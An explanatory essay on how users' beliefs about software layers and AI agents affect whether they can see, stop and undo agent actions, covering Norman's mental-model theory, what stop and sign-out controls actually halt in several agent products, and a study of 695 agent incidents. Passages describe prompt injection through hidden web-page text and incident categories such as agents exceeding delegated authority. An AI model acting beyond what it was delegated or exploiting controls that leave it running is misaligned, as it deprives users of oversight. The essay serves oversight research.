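# How users' understanding of software layers and AI agents affects their ability to oversee and stop them

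## Software layers, AI agents and mental models

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps towards a user's goal by operating tools, files, accounts or screens itself. The person who starts it usually also has to supervise it. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), which sets out principles for agents on Windows, states that users should be able to review an agent's plan, approve it and monitor its execution. Their ability to do this depends partly on the controls that the software offers and partly on what they believe about the software. They need to understand more than the agent, because it works through web pages, a browser, applications and an operating system, which come from different makers and have different powers.

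### The layers of a computer

A software layer is one level of this stack, with its own powers and controls. The operating system (Windows, macOS, Linux, or the system on a phone) lies beneath the other layers. It starts and stops programs, divides memory and processor time among them, and controls the disk and the network connection. Applications, such as a word processor or a mail program, come from thousands of companies and can do little alone. Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau explain in *Introduction to Operating Systems* (2020) that an application runs in a restricted "user mode" in which the hardware prevents it from writing to the disk or sending anything over the network directly. To do either, it must make a system call, a request that transfers control to the operating system, which does the work and returns control to the application.

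A program on disk does nothing until the operating system loads it into memory and runs it. The running program is called a process. *The Abstraction*, another chapter of the Arpaci-Dusseaus' textbook, lists what operating systems can do with a process: create it, destroy it by force, suspend and resume it, and report its state. The difference between a program, a process and a window matters to anyone trying to stop something, because a window is only what a process draws on the screen, and a process can run without one.

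An account is an identity that the operating system uses to run processes and to record who owns which files. A permission is a rule about what an account or a program may do, such as read a folder or use the camera. When someone opens a word processor, the process normally runs under that person's account and gets that account's permissions, including many it doesn't need. The operating system gives each process its own private memory, but it deliberately lets programs share files because people want to write a file in one program and open it in another. On a traditional desktop system, a program that can open one of a user's documents can generally open most of the others.

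A browser is an application that fetches and displays web pages. Google and Microsoft each make one. A page is a document that belongs to whoever runs the website, and a distant computer, the web server, supplies it on request. The browser and the page have different makers and different powers, but they are easy to confuse because they appear in one window. MDN's *Browsing the web*, a tutorial for beginners, warns that newcomers often confuse the browser with a search engine, because browsers tend to open on a search page and accept search terms in the address bar.

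Web pages can contain code from anyone, so browsers run that code in a sandbox, a process with very few permissions. For anything more, the code has to go through a privileged browser process that checks the request, according to *Storage and browser security*, so even an attacker who has taken over the page's process cannot read the user's documents folder. Browsers also apply the same-origin policy, which isolates two pages from each other unless the protocol, domain name and port in their addresses all match exactly, according to CS 161's *Same-Origin Policy*. A malicious site in one tab therefore cannot read the email open in another.

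### Agents as users of the other layers

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines agents as compound software systems that include one or more AI models and that operate and take actions within an environment. In such a system, the language model only produces output, and the ordinary code around it, called the harness, turns that output into actions.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes roughly how this works on a web page. The harness gives the model a text version of the page in which every button, link and field has an identifier. The model replies with an action and an identifier, such as "click element 1582", and the harness performs the click. Other agents work from a picture of the page, and the model gives screen coordinates instead. Some use both.

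Suppose a user asks such an agent to buy a train ticket and save it. The model picks out the payment button and the harness clicks it. The browser sends a request to the railway's server, which returns a page with the ticket. The browser then makes a system call to save the file, and the operating system checks whether the browser's account may write to that folder. These steps involve software from four or five organisations. The railway's server receives much the same request as it would if the user had clicked the button.

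Agents differ in which layers they operate. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) distinguishes web agents, which browse sites and fill in forms; computer-use agents, which control the mouse and keyboard across the whole desktop; coding agents, which edit files and run commands; and research agents, which search and summarise many sources. The categories overlap. Agents also differ in where they run. Perplexity's Comet is a browser with an agent built in, while Browser Use drives an ordinary browser from outside. ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual browser, according to *Agentic Web* (2025). In a Windows preview of late 2025, Microsoft gave each agent a separate account and a "workspace", a second Windows session that runs alongside the user's own. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the separate account lets the operating system control the agent's access independently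 of the user's. Users can tell very little from a chat box about whether an agent is part of the browser, a separate process on their machine or a process on somebody else's computer, or about whether it has their own permissions.

### Mental models and the systems they describe

A mental model is a user's beliefs about how a system works, which they use to predict its behavior and decide what to do. The idea comes from cognitive psychology. Donald Norman, then at the University of California, San Diego, developed the version most useful here.

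Norman's 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models* distinguishes four things. The first is the target system, *t*. A designer, teacher or engineer constructs a conceptual model of it, C(*t*), to be accurate, consistent and complete. The user's mental model, M(*t*), develops through use and usually has none of these qualities. The fourth is the researcher's account of the user's mental model, C(M(*t*)). Norman insisted on including it because researchers can only find out what models people have by studying them, and the resulting account can also be wrong.

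In *Cognitive Engineering*, Norman (1986) argued that a designer's understanding of a system reaches users only indirectly. The designer has a Design Model and the user forms a User's Model. The only link between them is the System Image, which is everything the user encounters, including the displays, controls, error messages and manual (which Norman noted people do not always read). A designer with a clear Design Model can still produce confused users if the System Image suggests something else.

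Norman's own refrigerator had two compartments and two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", so a user would naturally assume that each control set the temperature of one compartment. Norman suspected that the machine had a single cooling mechanism and a single thermostat, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. Adjusting either control affected both compartments. The owner learned almost nothing from trial and error because the temperature took 24 hours to settle.

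The Design Model can also differ from what the system does. Designers make mistakes about their own products, and they can more easily be wrong about an agent than about a refrigerator. Microsoft acknowledges that the AI models behind its agents may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs. A test of whether a user is right about an agent must therefore compare the user's beliefs with the system's behaviour, not with its maker's intentions.

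### Why a poor model usually works

Most people's mental models of their devices are poor, and most of the time this does no harm. Norman watched experienced users of pocket calculators solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, whichever calculator they were using. The simple four-function calculator needed two presses to clear everything, but the other types did not need clearing between problems. The habit reflected a wrong idea of how the calculators worked, but it was effective on all of them, took almost no effort and spared people from remembering how each one differed.

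The gap showed in unusual situations. One person needed to clear the display in the middle of a problem but balked, unsure whether the key would also erase the stored numbers. Someone faces a similar problem, with more at stake, when they want to halt an agent halfway through a job but don't know what the stop button stops.

Carroll and Olson (1987), in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, distinguish mental models from simple know-how. Many users get by on memorised sequences. People on the Michigan Terminal System, for example, printed files by typing two long lines of near-nonsense that they had learned by rote. A mental model, unlike a memorised sequence, includes a theory of what happens inside the machine, so users can "run" it to predict what an action would do. People need this when they are learning, facing a new task or trying to get out of an error. Norman similarly concluded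 that conceptual models probably matter only for learning and trouble-shooting but are essential there.

This creates a problem for oversight, because using a system while it works does little to prepare people for when it fails. UC Irvine's *Mental models*, a short set of course notes, says that structural models, which describe how a system is built and help when it fails, are hard to acquire through use alone. The notes offer no evidence, but the refrigerator example makes the claim plausible. A user may have successfully delegated a hundred tasks to an agent without ever having a reason to learn where it runs.

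### Where beliefs about applications stop working

People carry their mental models over from one product to the next. Google's *Mental Models*, a chapter of design guidance, gives the example of automatic photo tagging. Users assume that the software recognises a friend the way they would, but it may miss some pictures that show her from behind. Much of what people expect of agents comes from ordinary applications. They expect, roughly, that a program acts when the user clicks, stays inside its own window, and stops when the user closes that window. This was close enough to true of ordinary applications, although mail programs, for example, have always fetched mail unprompted.

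*Designing for Human-Agent Interaction* contrasts interfaces that let the user work on a task directly with interfaces in which the computer acts as an intermediary. With direct interaction, users who remember their clicks have a fair record of what happened. An agent given a goal chooses its own steps, and the user learns about them only if the interface shows them.

Agents can also work across applications, so even a user's correct beliefs about software can mislead them. A browser's same-origin policy limits how pages from different sites can interact, but it doesn't limit whoever is operating the browser. An agent with access to two tabs can read an email in one and type its contents into a form in the other, just as a person can. A user who knows that browsers keep sites apart may therefore wrongly conclude that nothing can pass between them while an agent is at work.

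Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a similar mistake that programmers can make. A .gitignore file lists the files that Git, a program for tracking versions of code, should leave out of its records, and programmers commonly list files containing passwords there. Someone who believes that a coding agent cannot read the listed files may send secrets to an outside company without realising it. Sanchez and colleagues give this as an illustration and do not report an incident. The belief is natural, because Git does follow the list and the user assumes that the agent does too.

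Closing the window no longer reliably stops an agent either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 products and attributes higher risks to the five browser-based agents among them because they can run in the background, start in response to events and carry out transactions directly. By March 2026 agents could work on their own for hours, as CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) reported. According to Microsoft's list of known issues for the Windows preview, a user who tries to shut down the computer while an agent has an open conversation may see the warning "Someone else is still using this PC." The message is accurate in the sense that the agent has its own account, but a user with an older mental model of the computer would look for another person or suspect an intruder. Microsoft's remedy is to close the conversation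 or quit Copilot, the company's assistant, from its icon in the system tray.

*Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) compares today's design considerations with the earlier literature on interface agents. It finds that users' mental models and expectations are the only category the earlier work did not discuss in depth, so designers have little older research on them to draw on.

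### What a successful intervention requires

An intervention is any act by which a user pauses, redirects, takes over from or ends an agent's work. Norman's 1986 theory of action helps break it into stages. A computer user sets a goal, forms an intention, specifies and executes a sequence of actions, then perceives the system's new state, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. Norman noted that the order changes when a person is monitoring an operation already under way. An indicator drifts or an alarm goes off, and the person has to diagnose what is happening before forming a goal. The supervisor of an agent is in that situation. *How Might People Interact with Agents* (Norman, 1997) adds that such a person would afterwards need to be able to trace the actual sequence of acts and undo any that were unwarranted.

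Applied to a computer with several layers, this gives a chain of five steps:

1. The user knows what is acting, whether that is the agent, a web page, an application or another person.
2. The user sees what it is doing.
3. The user recognises that something is wrong.
4. The user reaches a control that works on the thing that is acting.
5. The user reverses the damage.

Users can sometimes stop an agent without completing every step in the chain. Someone who doesn't know what is acting can still switch off the computer, which works if the agent runs on it. But a failure at any step can be enough to defeat oversight, and these failures have different causes.

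The Windows preview contains examples of both main kinds of failure. Only an administrator could turn on the agent features, but doing so turned them on for every user of the machine. Another member of the household might therefore meet an agent with no reason to suspect that the computer had one, which is a failure of belief at the first step. Later builds let users set each agent's access to six personal folders, with "Never allow" as one option. Anyone who took "Never allow" to mean that the agent could open no files would be mistaken, because agent accounts can still open any folder that is open to all signed-in users.

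Earlier builds had a different defect. Users could keep agents out of those six folders only by switching the agent features off altogether. Even a user who understood this perfectly could not have a working agent that stayed out of Documents. Fixing this required a new control rather than better explanations, and Microsoft announced one in December 2025.

The two kinds of failure look alike from outside because in both cases the agent did something harmful and the user did not prevent it. Telling them apart requires an accurate account of what the controls do and experiments on what users believe. At the fifth step, better explanations and better controls may not help, because some actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email that a stranger has already read.

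## Describing what is running and which controls reach it

A system description is an accurate written account of what runs where, whose permissions it has, and what each control stops. Researchers have to write one before they can test users' beliefs about an agent. If a user says "I closed it, so it stopped", a researcher can't tell whether that is wrong without knowing what closing it does.

An agent has several parts, which can sit on different computers and stop at different times. There is the model and the harness that carries out its choices, and usually also a browser or other tools, a list of scheduled jobs, and connections to outside accounts such as email. For each part the description records:

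- where it runs
- whose account it uses, both on the computer and on each website
- what it can reach
- what it does when nobody is watching
- what each control halts, and what that control leaves running

Users can easily underestimate an agent's reach if they judge it by the agent's visible actions. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises to carry it out. A click on "Confirm", for example, carries all the authority of the signed-in account. Someone gave the agent that authority when they connected tools, sessions and permissions to it, so a failure that appears during a task may have originated during setup.

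The maker's documentation provides a first draft of the description. For example, in its instructions for ChatGPT's remote browser, OpenAI tells users to stop the task if the browser opens the wrong site, but does not explain what happens to a form the browser has just submitted. Whoever writes the description has to fill such gaps by trying each control on a test account and checking what keeps running.

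The description also needs a date, because an old one can omit things the agent can now do. The AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* describes an agent that OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. The successor also changes quickly. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out signing in to websites and making payments. The current version describes a browser that signs in, stays signed in for later tasks, and asks for confirmation before it pays.

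### Five arrangements

Closing a tab stops some agents but not others. In Chrome, a user can end a Gemini browsing task by clicking Stop or closing the tab it is working in, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps going even after the user shuts down their computer. The products of 2025 and 2026 fall into roughly five arrangements, and the same user action has different effects across them.

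ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer that OpenAI provides. It has its own cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser, and it does not use the open tabs, saved passwords or sign-ins on the user's device. Signing out of a shop on a laptop therefore does not end the cloud browser's session with that shop. To end it, the user has to find the cloud browser's settings and clear that site's data. ChatGPT also chooses between this browser and a connected app, such as a link to the user's email account, and the user turns the two off in different places.

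Some work runs without an open conversation. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes jobs that run at set times or in response to events such as a new Gmail message. Event-triggered jobs can run up to 720 times a day. Deleting the associated chat pauses the job, but the chat remains if the user deletes only the job. Connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature can automatically create a weekly update, so a user may have a job they never set up.

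An agent in the user's browser works in tabs that the user can switch to, and it may act on sites where the user is already signed in. It looks like part of the browser, which can mislead users about where it runs. Anthropic's Claude appears in a side panel in Chrome, but Anthropic's *Using Claude in Chrome safely* explains that the session runs in the cloud. If the task needs files on the user's computer, the separate Claude desktop application must also be open. The panel can therefore depend on software in the browser, in the cloud and on the desktop. Users can withdraw Claude's access to particular websites in the extension's settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

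Chrome's rule about closing the tab has an exception when Gemini Spark, another Google agent, is directing the browsing. According to *Chrome auto-browse*, a guide by the software vendor eesel AI, Spark may continue with another tool or a remote browser after the user stops the work in Chrome. The user then has to press a separate Stop button in Spark's text box.

The ChatGPT desktop application can operate other programs, use its built-in browser, or work in the user's regular Chrome with its existing sign-ins. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists these as three separate plugins. To withdraw access, a user must go to one settings page for desktop programs and Chrome sites, and another for the built-in browser. On a Mac, operating other programs requires the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions. OpenAI's setup instructions don't mention a separate account for the agent.

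According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, where it cannot directly open files on the user's computer, but in the desktop application it can also run locally and open those files with permission. Users struggled with this distinction from the start. In July, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation and commented that the company was trying "(unsuccessfully)" to clarify the product. At that time, OpenAI wrote that desktop threads stayed on the computer. On its current page, OpenAI warns that it may store messages and task context in the cloud even when the work runs locally.

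Windows is the clearest example of an operating system with a built-in way to tell an agent's work from the user's. Programs operated by Microsoft's Copilot Actions feature run under the separate agent account described earlier, so the system can distinguish the two. But Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes agents that have no account of their own and run in the user's session, where developers can tag the agents' processes so that investigators can identify them later.

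The account an agent runs under is separate from the container that limits it. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Execution Containers, in which a developer declares an agent's limits and Windows enforces them. Microsoft made them generally available on 7 October 2026, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), a Brazilian news report. In enforcement mode Windows blocks unauthorised operations, and in learning mode it blocks and logs them. In permissive mode it only logs what it would have blocked. A system description is therefore incomplete if it records that an agent runs in a container but omits the mode, because in permissive mode the container stops nothing. Controls that would use Microsoft's identity services to separate an agent's activity from an employee's were still to come.

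The Windows preview also had effects beyond the visible task. In its known issues, Microsoft reports that the computer would not go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and that on some company machines the agent accounts' profiles stayed on the disk after the conversation had closed.

**Some self-hosted agents take orders through a chat app.** OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is the best-known example. The user installs it on a machine they control and can message it from a phone. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes what runs on that machine. A gateway receives messages and passes them to the runtime, the harness's central program, which calls the model (often on another company's server) and carries out the actions the model requests. Timers also wake the runtime, and it works through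 a queue of pending tasks. The chat app is only a channel to the agent, and how much of the agent's activity appears there depends on the gateway and on the level of detail the user has configured.

In their simplified algorithm, the runtime waits for an event, such as a chat message, then lets the model and tools take turns until the job is finished or reaches a maximum number of steps. It handles the next event only after that, so a runtime built exactly like this would not process a "stop" message until the job had ended. Real products may check for interruptions earlier, but the user cannot tell from the chat window, so the system description has to record whether they do.

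### What enforces the limits

Pirch and colleagues use OpenClaw and its relatives to draw a detailed comparison between an agent and an operating system:

| In the agent | In the operating system | Shared role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Untrusted party that makes requests |
| Runtime | Kernel, the privileged core | Decides on requests and carries them out |
| Tools | System calls | Fixed ways of asking for something |
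| Skills, which are installable instructions for a kind of task | Programs | Units that add abilities |
| The text the model is working from | Memory | Temporary storage |
| Files | Disk storage | Permanent storage |
| Gateway | Network | Communication |
| Timers | Scheduler | Decides what runs when |

The comparison with operating systems is most useful where agents differ from them. An operating system enforces its rules from beneath the applications, but Pirch and colleagues found that in many OpenClaw-style agents, the model, the runtime's core, the tools, the memory and the file access all sit in one application-level trust domain. These parts run with much the same privileges, and often no layer with higher privileges keeps them apart.

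One study examined four agents, the most-starred on the code-sharing site GitHub from each of four design types. All four put trusted instructions and untrusted material into the same text for the model, so a sentence hidden on a web page could influence what the agent did next with an unrelated tool. All four also checked file access at the same privilege level they used to process incoming messages. But they were not equally exposed. NemoClaw, for instance, runs the whole agent inside a sandbox and filters its network traffic, whereas IronClaw restricts tools it calls directly but not those it reaches through an outside connector.

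These results apply to open agents that users extend themselves. Pirch and colleagues left out hosted assistants and coding agents, whose makers control the boundaries more tightly, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT's cloud browser has the same weakness.

A system description should state what enforces each limit. "Never open the tax folder" might be an instruction to the model, a check in the agent's own code, or a rule that the operating system applies from outside the agent. All three can look identical on a settings page, but only the operating system's rule still holds if a malicious web page has taken over the agent. OpenClaw-style agents keep some of their security guidance in text files that the model reads, and Pirch and colleagues warn that later text can override it. They suggest that skills should instead declare the permissions they need, as Android and iOS applications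 do, and that the runtime should enforce them.

The comparison is less useful for explaining how to stop an agent, because its "user" is the language model and it has no row for the person who gives the orders and may want to withdraw them. It is also easy to confuse with the term "OS agents", which *OS Agents* (Hu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses for any agent that works through the interfaces an operating system provides, on computers or phones. Such an agent need not be part of the operating system or have any of its protections.

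### The evidence from 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study published in November, offers the broadest look at how these arrangements fail. The researchers started with two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of 98 agent products, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles, and found 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

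Two researchers then checked each candidate against its news sources. They dropped 135 that did not involve an agent, 52 in which no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 in which the harm had not arisen between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695. The team also screened 280 of the records the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study, all of which fitted the existing categories. If that rate holds for the rest, about 230 relevant incidents are missing.

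The researchers built those categories from the incidents, starting with a random sample of 200 and revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They also coded autonomy, which was low when the user was involved each time the system contributed and high when the agent led while the user delegated, approved or observed. Two coders independently classified 139 incidents to test the scheme. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes.

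They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high. All 12 failure modes occurred in both groups, and one incident could count under several:

| Failure mode | What happens | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | People do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear provenance | Users cannot tell where information came from or who checked it | 184 | 40 |
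| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or plans to do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | The agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it has effects | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to prevent its effect | 6 | 54 |
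| Intervention or handoff failure | An attempt to stop it or take over does not work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | The people affected cannot undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | Behaviour moves away from its role or the user's wishes over time | 43 | 13 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
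| Unhealthy dependency | People come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 49 | 5 |

These counts do not measure how often agents fail in use, because nobody knows how many tasks ran without trouble. The databases also depend on what journalists chose to report, and rarely include failures that a company caught internally. The table is a reason to check for all 12 modes, but the counts are too incomplete to rank them.

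Wang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that the configuration, more than the model, determines what users can know, see, stop and undo. Part of this is close to true by definition. For example, the configuration determines whether a deleted file goes to a recycle bin, and a more capable model would not change that.

The empirical support for this claim is weaker than you would expect from 695 cases. A direct test would be to run one model on the same task under several configurations and see what users could stop or undo. Wang and colleagues recommend such evaluations but did not run one. Their incidents come from different products between 2016 and 2026, with most of the high-autonomy cases in the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer systems. The databases also do not record whether an approval step existed or how many actions came between the last human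 input and the harm, so two bands of autonomy had to substitute for these details. Cases in which a user approved a full plan in advance are classed as high autonomy, as are cases in which a user saw only a summary afterwards.

In ChatGPT Work, a user can pick the same model whether the work runs in the cloud or locally, but that choice of where it runs changes what the agent can reach and which controls matter. The cloud version cannot open a folder on the user's computer, and it continues when that computer is off. The local version can open the folder if the user permits it.

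The model still matters when control depends on its cooperation, such as when a user can restrain an agent only by typing an instruction. The user's beliefs also matter, because people cannot use a control they don't know about. The study cannot separate wrong beliefs from other causes. While revising the categories, the team put incidents in which users could not tell what an agent could access under "boundary violation", together with incidents in which the agent did more than the user had asked.

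### A travel-booking agent

A finished description might read like this invented example. A company offers an agent that books travel. The user types requests into a web page, but the agent and its browser run on the company's computers. The browser is signed in to the user's airline account, and the agent is connected to the user's email. The agent checks fares every morning at seven. It is now halfway through booking a flight to Lisbon and must ask for approval before paying.

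| What the user does | What this halts | What continues or remains |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the chat tab | The display on the user's screen | The agent goes on with the booking until it needs approval. The morning check still runs. |
| Presses stop | The Lisbon booking, after the step already under way | The morning check, the airline session and the email connection. If the user had approved payment and the airline had received it, the purchase stands. |
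| Signs out of the travel company's website | The user's access to the chat on that device | Everything that continues after closing the tab. Approval requests wait where the user no longer sees them. |
| Signs out of the airline on a laptop | The laptop's session with the airline | The remote browser's own session, which the agent can still use |
| Revokes the agent's airline access by clearing that site's data in the remote browser | The agent's use of the user's airline account | Searches on other sites, the morning check of public fares and the email connection |
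| Revokes the email connection | Any further reading of the user's email | Messages that the agent has already copied into the chat, and all its work on websites |

No single row's control shuts the agent down. To stop it from doing anything more, a user must press stop and delete the morning check. To take back its access, the user must clear the airline's data and disconnect the email. If the airline has already issued a ticket, only the airline can cancel it.

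"Signing out" has two rows because it could mean two things. A user who tries the wrong one sees a login page and may think the agent has stopped when it is still running.

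## Finding out what users believe is acting

Researchers can compare users' beliefs with a description of the system, but they first have to find out what users believe. This is hard because users rarely put their beliefs into words and may form some only when a researcher asks.

### Ways of asking

Sanchez and colleagues sort the methods into four families: talk led by the researcher, talk led by the participant, structured judgements, and artefacts such as drawings. They argue that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, so the results are hard to compare. A study using drawings and one using a quiz could produce conflicting results about the same users even if both were done correctly.

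In an interview, the researcher can follow up on surprising answers and so find beliefs that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. Interviews can also create beliefs, because someone who has never wondered where an agent runs will usually offer an answer if asked, and may have thought of it only then.

Thinking aloud means saying what comes to mind while doing a task, as Norman's calculator users did. Because users state their beliefs as they act, the researcher can see which beliefs affect what they do. But people go quiet when they concentrate, and they seldom mention what they take for granted. The researcher's prompts can also change what users notice. For example, asking "What do you think is happening now?" during a long silence hints that something may be wrong.

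Another method is teach-back, in which users explain the system to the researcher as if to a newcomer. Gaps in their understanding show up quickly because they have to describe how each step leads to the next. However, the method favours fluent talkers, and some people will invent a link between steps to keep the explanation going.

When people draw a system, they have to include every party they think is involved and connect the ones that communicate, so a missing company is easy to spot. However, a drawing can make a belief look more definite than it is. The researcher also chooses what people draw, and a diagram of where data goes may not show what they think a stop button does.

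### Why prediction questions test more

A prediction question describes a situation and asks what will happen. It tests more than asking for a definition does, because people can learn a definition without being able to apply it. A user might correctly say that an agent is "an AI that carries out tasks for you" and still believe it stops when the tab closes. To answer, the user has to do what Carroll and Olson called running the model, and the researcher can check the prediction against the system description.

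Here are four questions about the invented travel-booking agent from the previous section:

| Question | Correct answer | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| You close the chat tab during a booking. Does the agent carry on? | Yes, until it needs approval | The user thinks the agent runs inside the tab |
| You press stop while the agent is comparing flights. Will it still buy the ticket? | No | The user thinks the button affects only the display |
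| You press stop. Will the agent check fares tomorrow morning? | Yes | The user thinks one button covers everything |
| You sign out of the airline on your laptop. Can the agent still use your airline account? | Yes | The user thinks the agent shares the laptop's sign-in |

The question about buying the ticket is partly meant to identify people who think nothing ever stops an agent, since they would get the other three right. People can also guess correctly or be right for a bad reason, so it's worth asking them to explain their answers. In a related kind of question, researchers have asked users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, whether Amazon or an outside developer was behind a reply.

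Prediction questions can only cover situations that the researcher has thought of. It therefore makes sense to start with interviews or drawings, then use prediction questions once the researcher knows which mistakes to look for. A user who predicts correctly may still not find the button in time, and checking that takes a behavioural test.

### When it helps to know how something works

Even a perfect measure of users' beliefs would matter little if people could operate a system equally well without understanding it. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983; published in *Cognitive Science* in 1984) tested whether they can, with 40 people and a small panel of switches, buttons and lights.

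Half of the participants first learned how the panel worked, through a story based on *Star Trek*. In the story, power flowed from the starship to a booster and then into two accumulators, and a knob connected one of the accumulators to the ship's phasers. This group had a diagram of the system and had to pass a quiz on it. The other half weren't taught how the panel worked. Both groups then learned the same ten procedures for making a light flash, or for reporting that it couldn't be done. Two were for normal use and eight for malfunctions.

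People who knew the workings learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, against 270 for the others. A week later, they responded correctly 78% of the time, against 71%, and when a procedure contained unnecessary steps that could be skipped, they skipped them 48% of the time, against 16%. But learning the workings had taken 19 minutes and saved less than 13 minutes of training on the ten procedures, so it was not a faster way to learn them overall.

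The benefit was also uneven, and was largest for two procedures for switching to the other accumulator when one had failed. The rote learners took more than twice as long to learn these. In another malfunction, the phasers were broken. An indicator showed that the main accumulator was fine, so there was no point in trying the other one, yet most people in both groups tried it anyway. People who knew the workings were also more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, which made up 28% of their errors, against 5% of the rote learners'. Being told how a device works can apparently lead people to conclude wrongly that a control is not worth trying.

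Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing how a device works helps people only when they can use that knowledge to infer what to do, and that its depth matters much less. They point out that almost everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the network operates. In their second experiment, people had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. Those who knew how the device worked reasoned from that knowledge and needed almost the minimum time. The others found procedures that were about as correct, but by trial and error and with much more effort. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that knowing a system's overall function or general principles was not important.

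If this carries over to agents, telling users that an agent's browser runs on the company's computer will help them stop it, because they can work out that shutting their laptop leaves the agent running. Telling them that the agent contains a large language model will not help. Explaining may matter even more for agents than for the panel, where a failed attempt only wasted time. Someone who learns by trial and error what an agent's stop button does may learn it after the agent has paid for something.

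Kieras and Bovair's experiment has an important limit here. It compared people who had a correct model of the panel with people who had no model, whereas many people come to agents with a wrong one. The panel also had only a few controls and behaved consistently.

### Confusion about older layers

People were confused about software layers long before agents arrived. In 2009 a team from Google stopped passers-by in Times Square, New York, and asked them what a browser was. They asked over 50 people, according to swissmiss' *What is a Browser?* (2009), and fewer than 8% knew, as MediaPost's *How Does Google Sell The World On Chrome?* reported. Most confused a browser with a search engine, wrote Buckler, in *What is a Web Browser?*

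The 8% figure is weak evidence. If the team spoke to about 50 people, it represents only four of them. The sample was whoever walked past that day and agreed to talk, although Buckler calls it random. Google also had its own browser to promote, and its Creative Lab made the video of the interviews, as Real Story Group's *A browser is a search engine?* pointed out. But students in Rotterdam repeated the question and got mostly the same answers, so the confusion was probably real and fairly common.

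It is harder to say whether this confusion did any harm, because the interviewers had asked for a definition. Willison (2009) despaired of a secure web, reasonably asking what chance people had of surfing safely if they didn't understand browsers, websites or operating systems. A more useful interview question would have been: "A web page shows a box asking for your Windows password. Who receives what you type?" Being able to define "browser" might not predict whether someone gets that right.

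Pew Research Center's *Results of the “Web IQ” Quiz*, from 2014, has a far better sample, a nationally representative group of 1,066 American internet users who answered 17 questions. Only one in five college graduates knew that the internet and the World Wide Web are different. Younger people, who grew up with the technology, were as likely as older ones to get this wrong. But this question, too, mostly tests vocabulary. The distinction matters when someone closes the browser and assumes the computer has stopped sending data, and the quiz did not test for that belief.

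### Who is involved when a chatbot books a hotel

Plug-ins, which let a chatbot use other services such as a hotel search, brought more parties into a single window. For *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, who had all used chatbots before. This is a different team from the one that coded the 695 incidents.

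Each participant tried to book a hotel in New York twice, once with Google's Gemini and once with ChatGPT, in varying order. Gemini searched through Google Hotels, so one company owned both the chatbot and the plug-in. ChatGPT searched through Expedia, an outside company. The researchers supplied the prompts because the chatbots had responded too inconsistently in pilot sessions. They also gave participants a false identity to book with. They stopped each participant just before the booking went through and used a screenshot of a successful Gemini booking to show the outcome. Participants then drew where they believed their information had gone, thinking aloud as they drew.

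The researchers found four mental models in the drawings and transcripts. They use "Agent" here to mean a go-between.

| Model | What the person believes | People who held it about Gemini | People who held it about ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | The chatbot actively makes the booking and exchanges information with its parent company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | The chatbot is a window onto the parent company, which arranges the booking through the plug-in | 4 | 0 |
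| Representation | The chatbot and the parent company are one and the same | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | The chatbot passes information straight to the plug-in, with no parent company involved | 9 | 21 |

These beliefs affected whom people trusted, but not always in the same way. One participant thought Google had strict rules for personal data but did not assume that Gemini followed them. Two others saw Gemini and Google as the same thing, but one was fairly comfortable giving Gemini payment details because Google was familiar, while the other refused because of Google's record on privacy.

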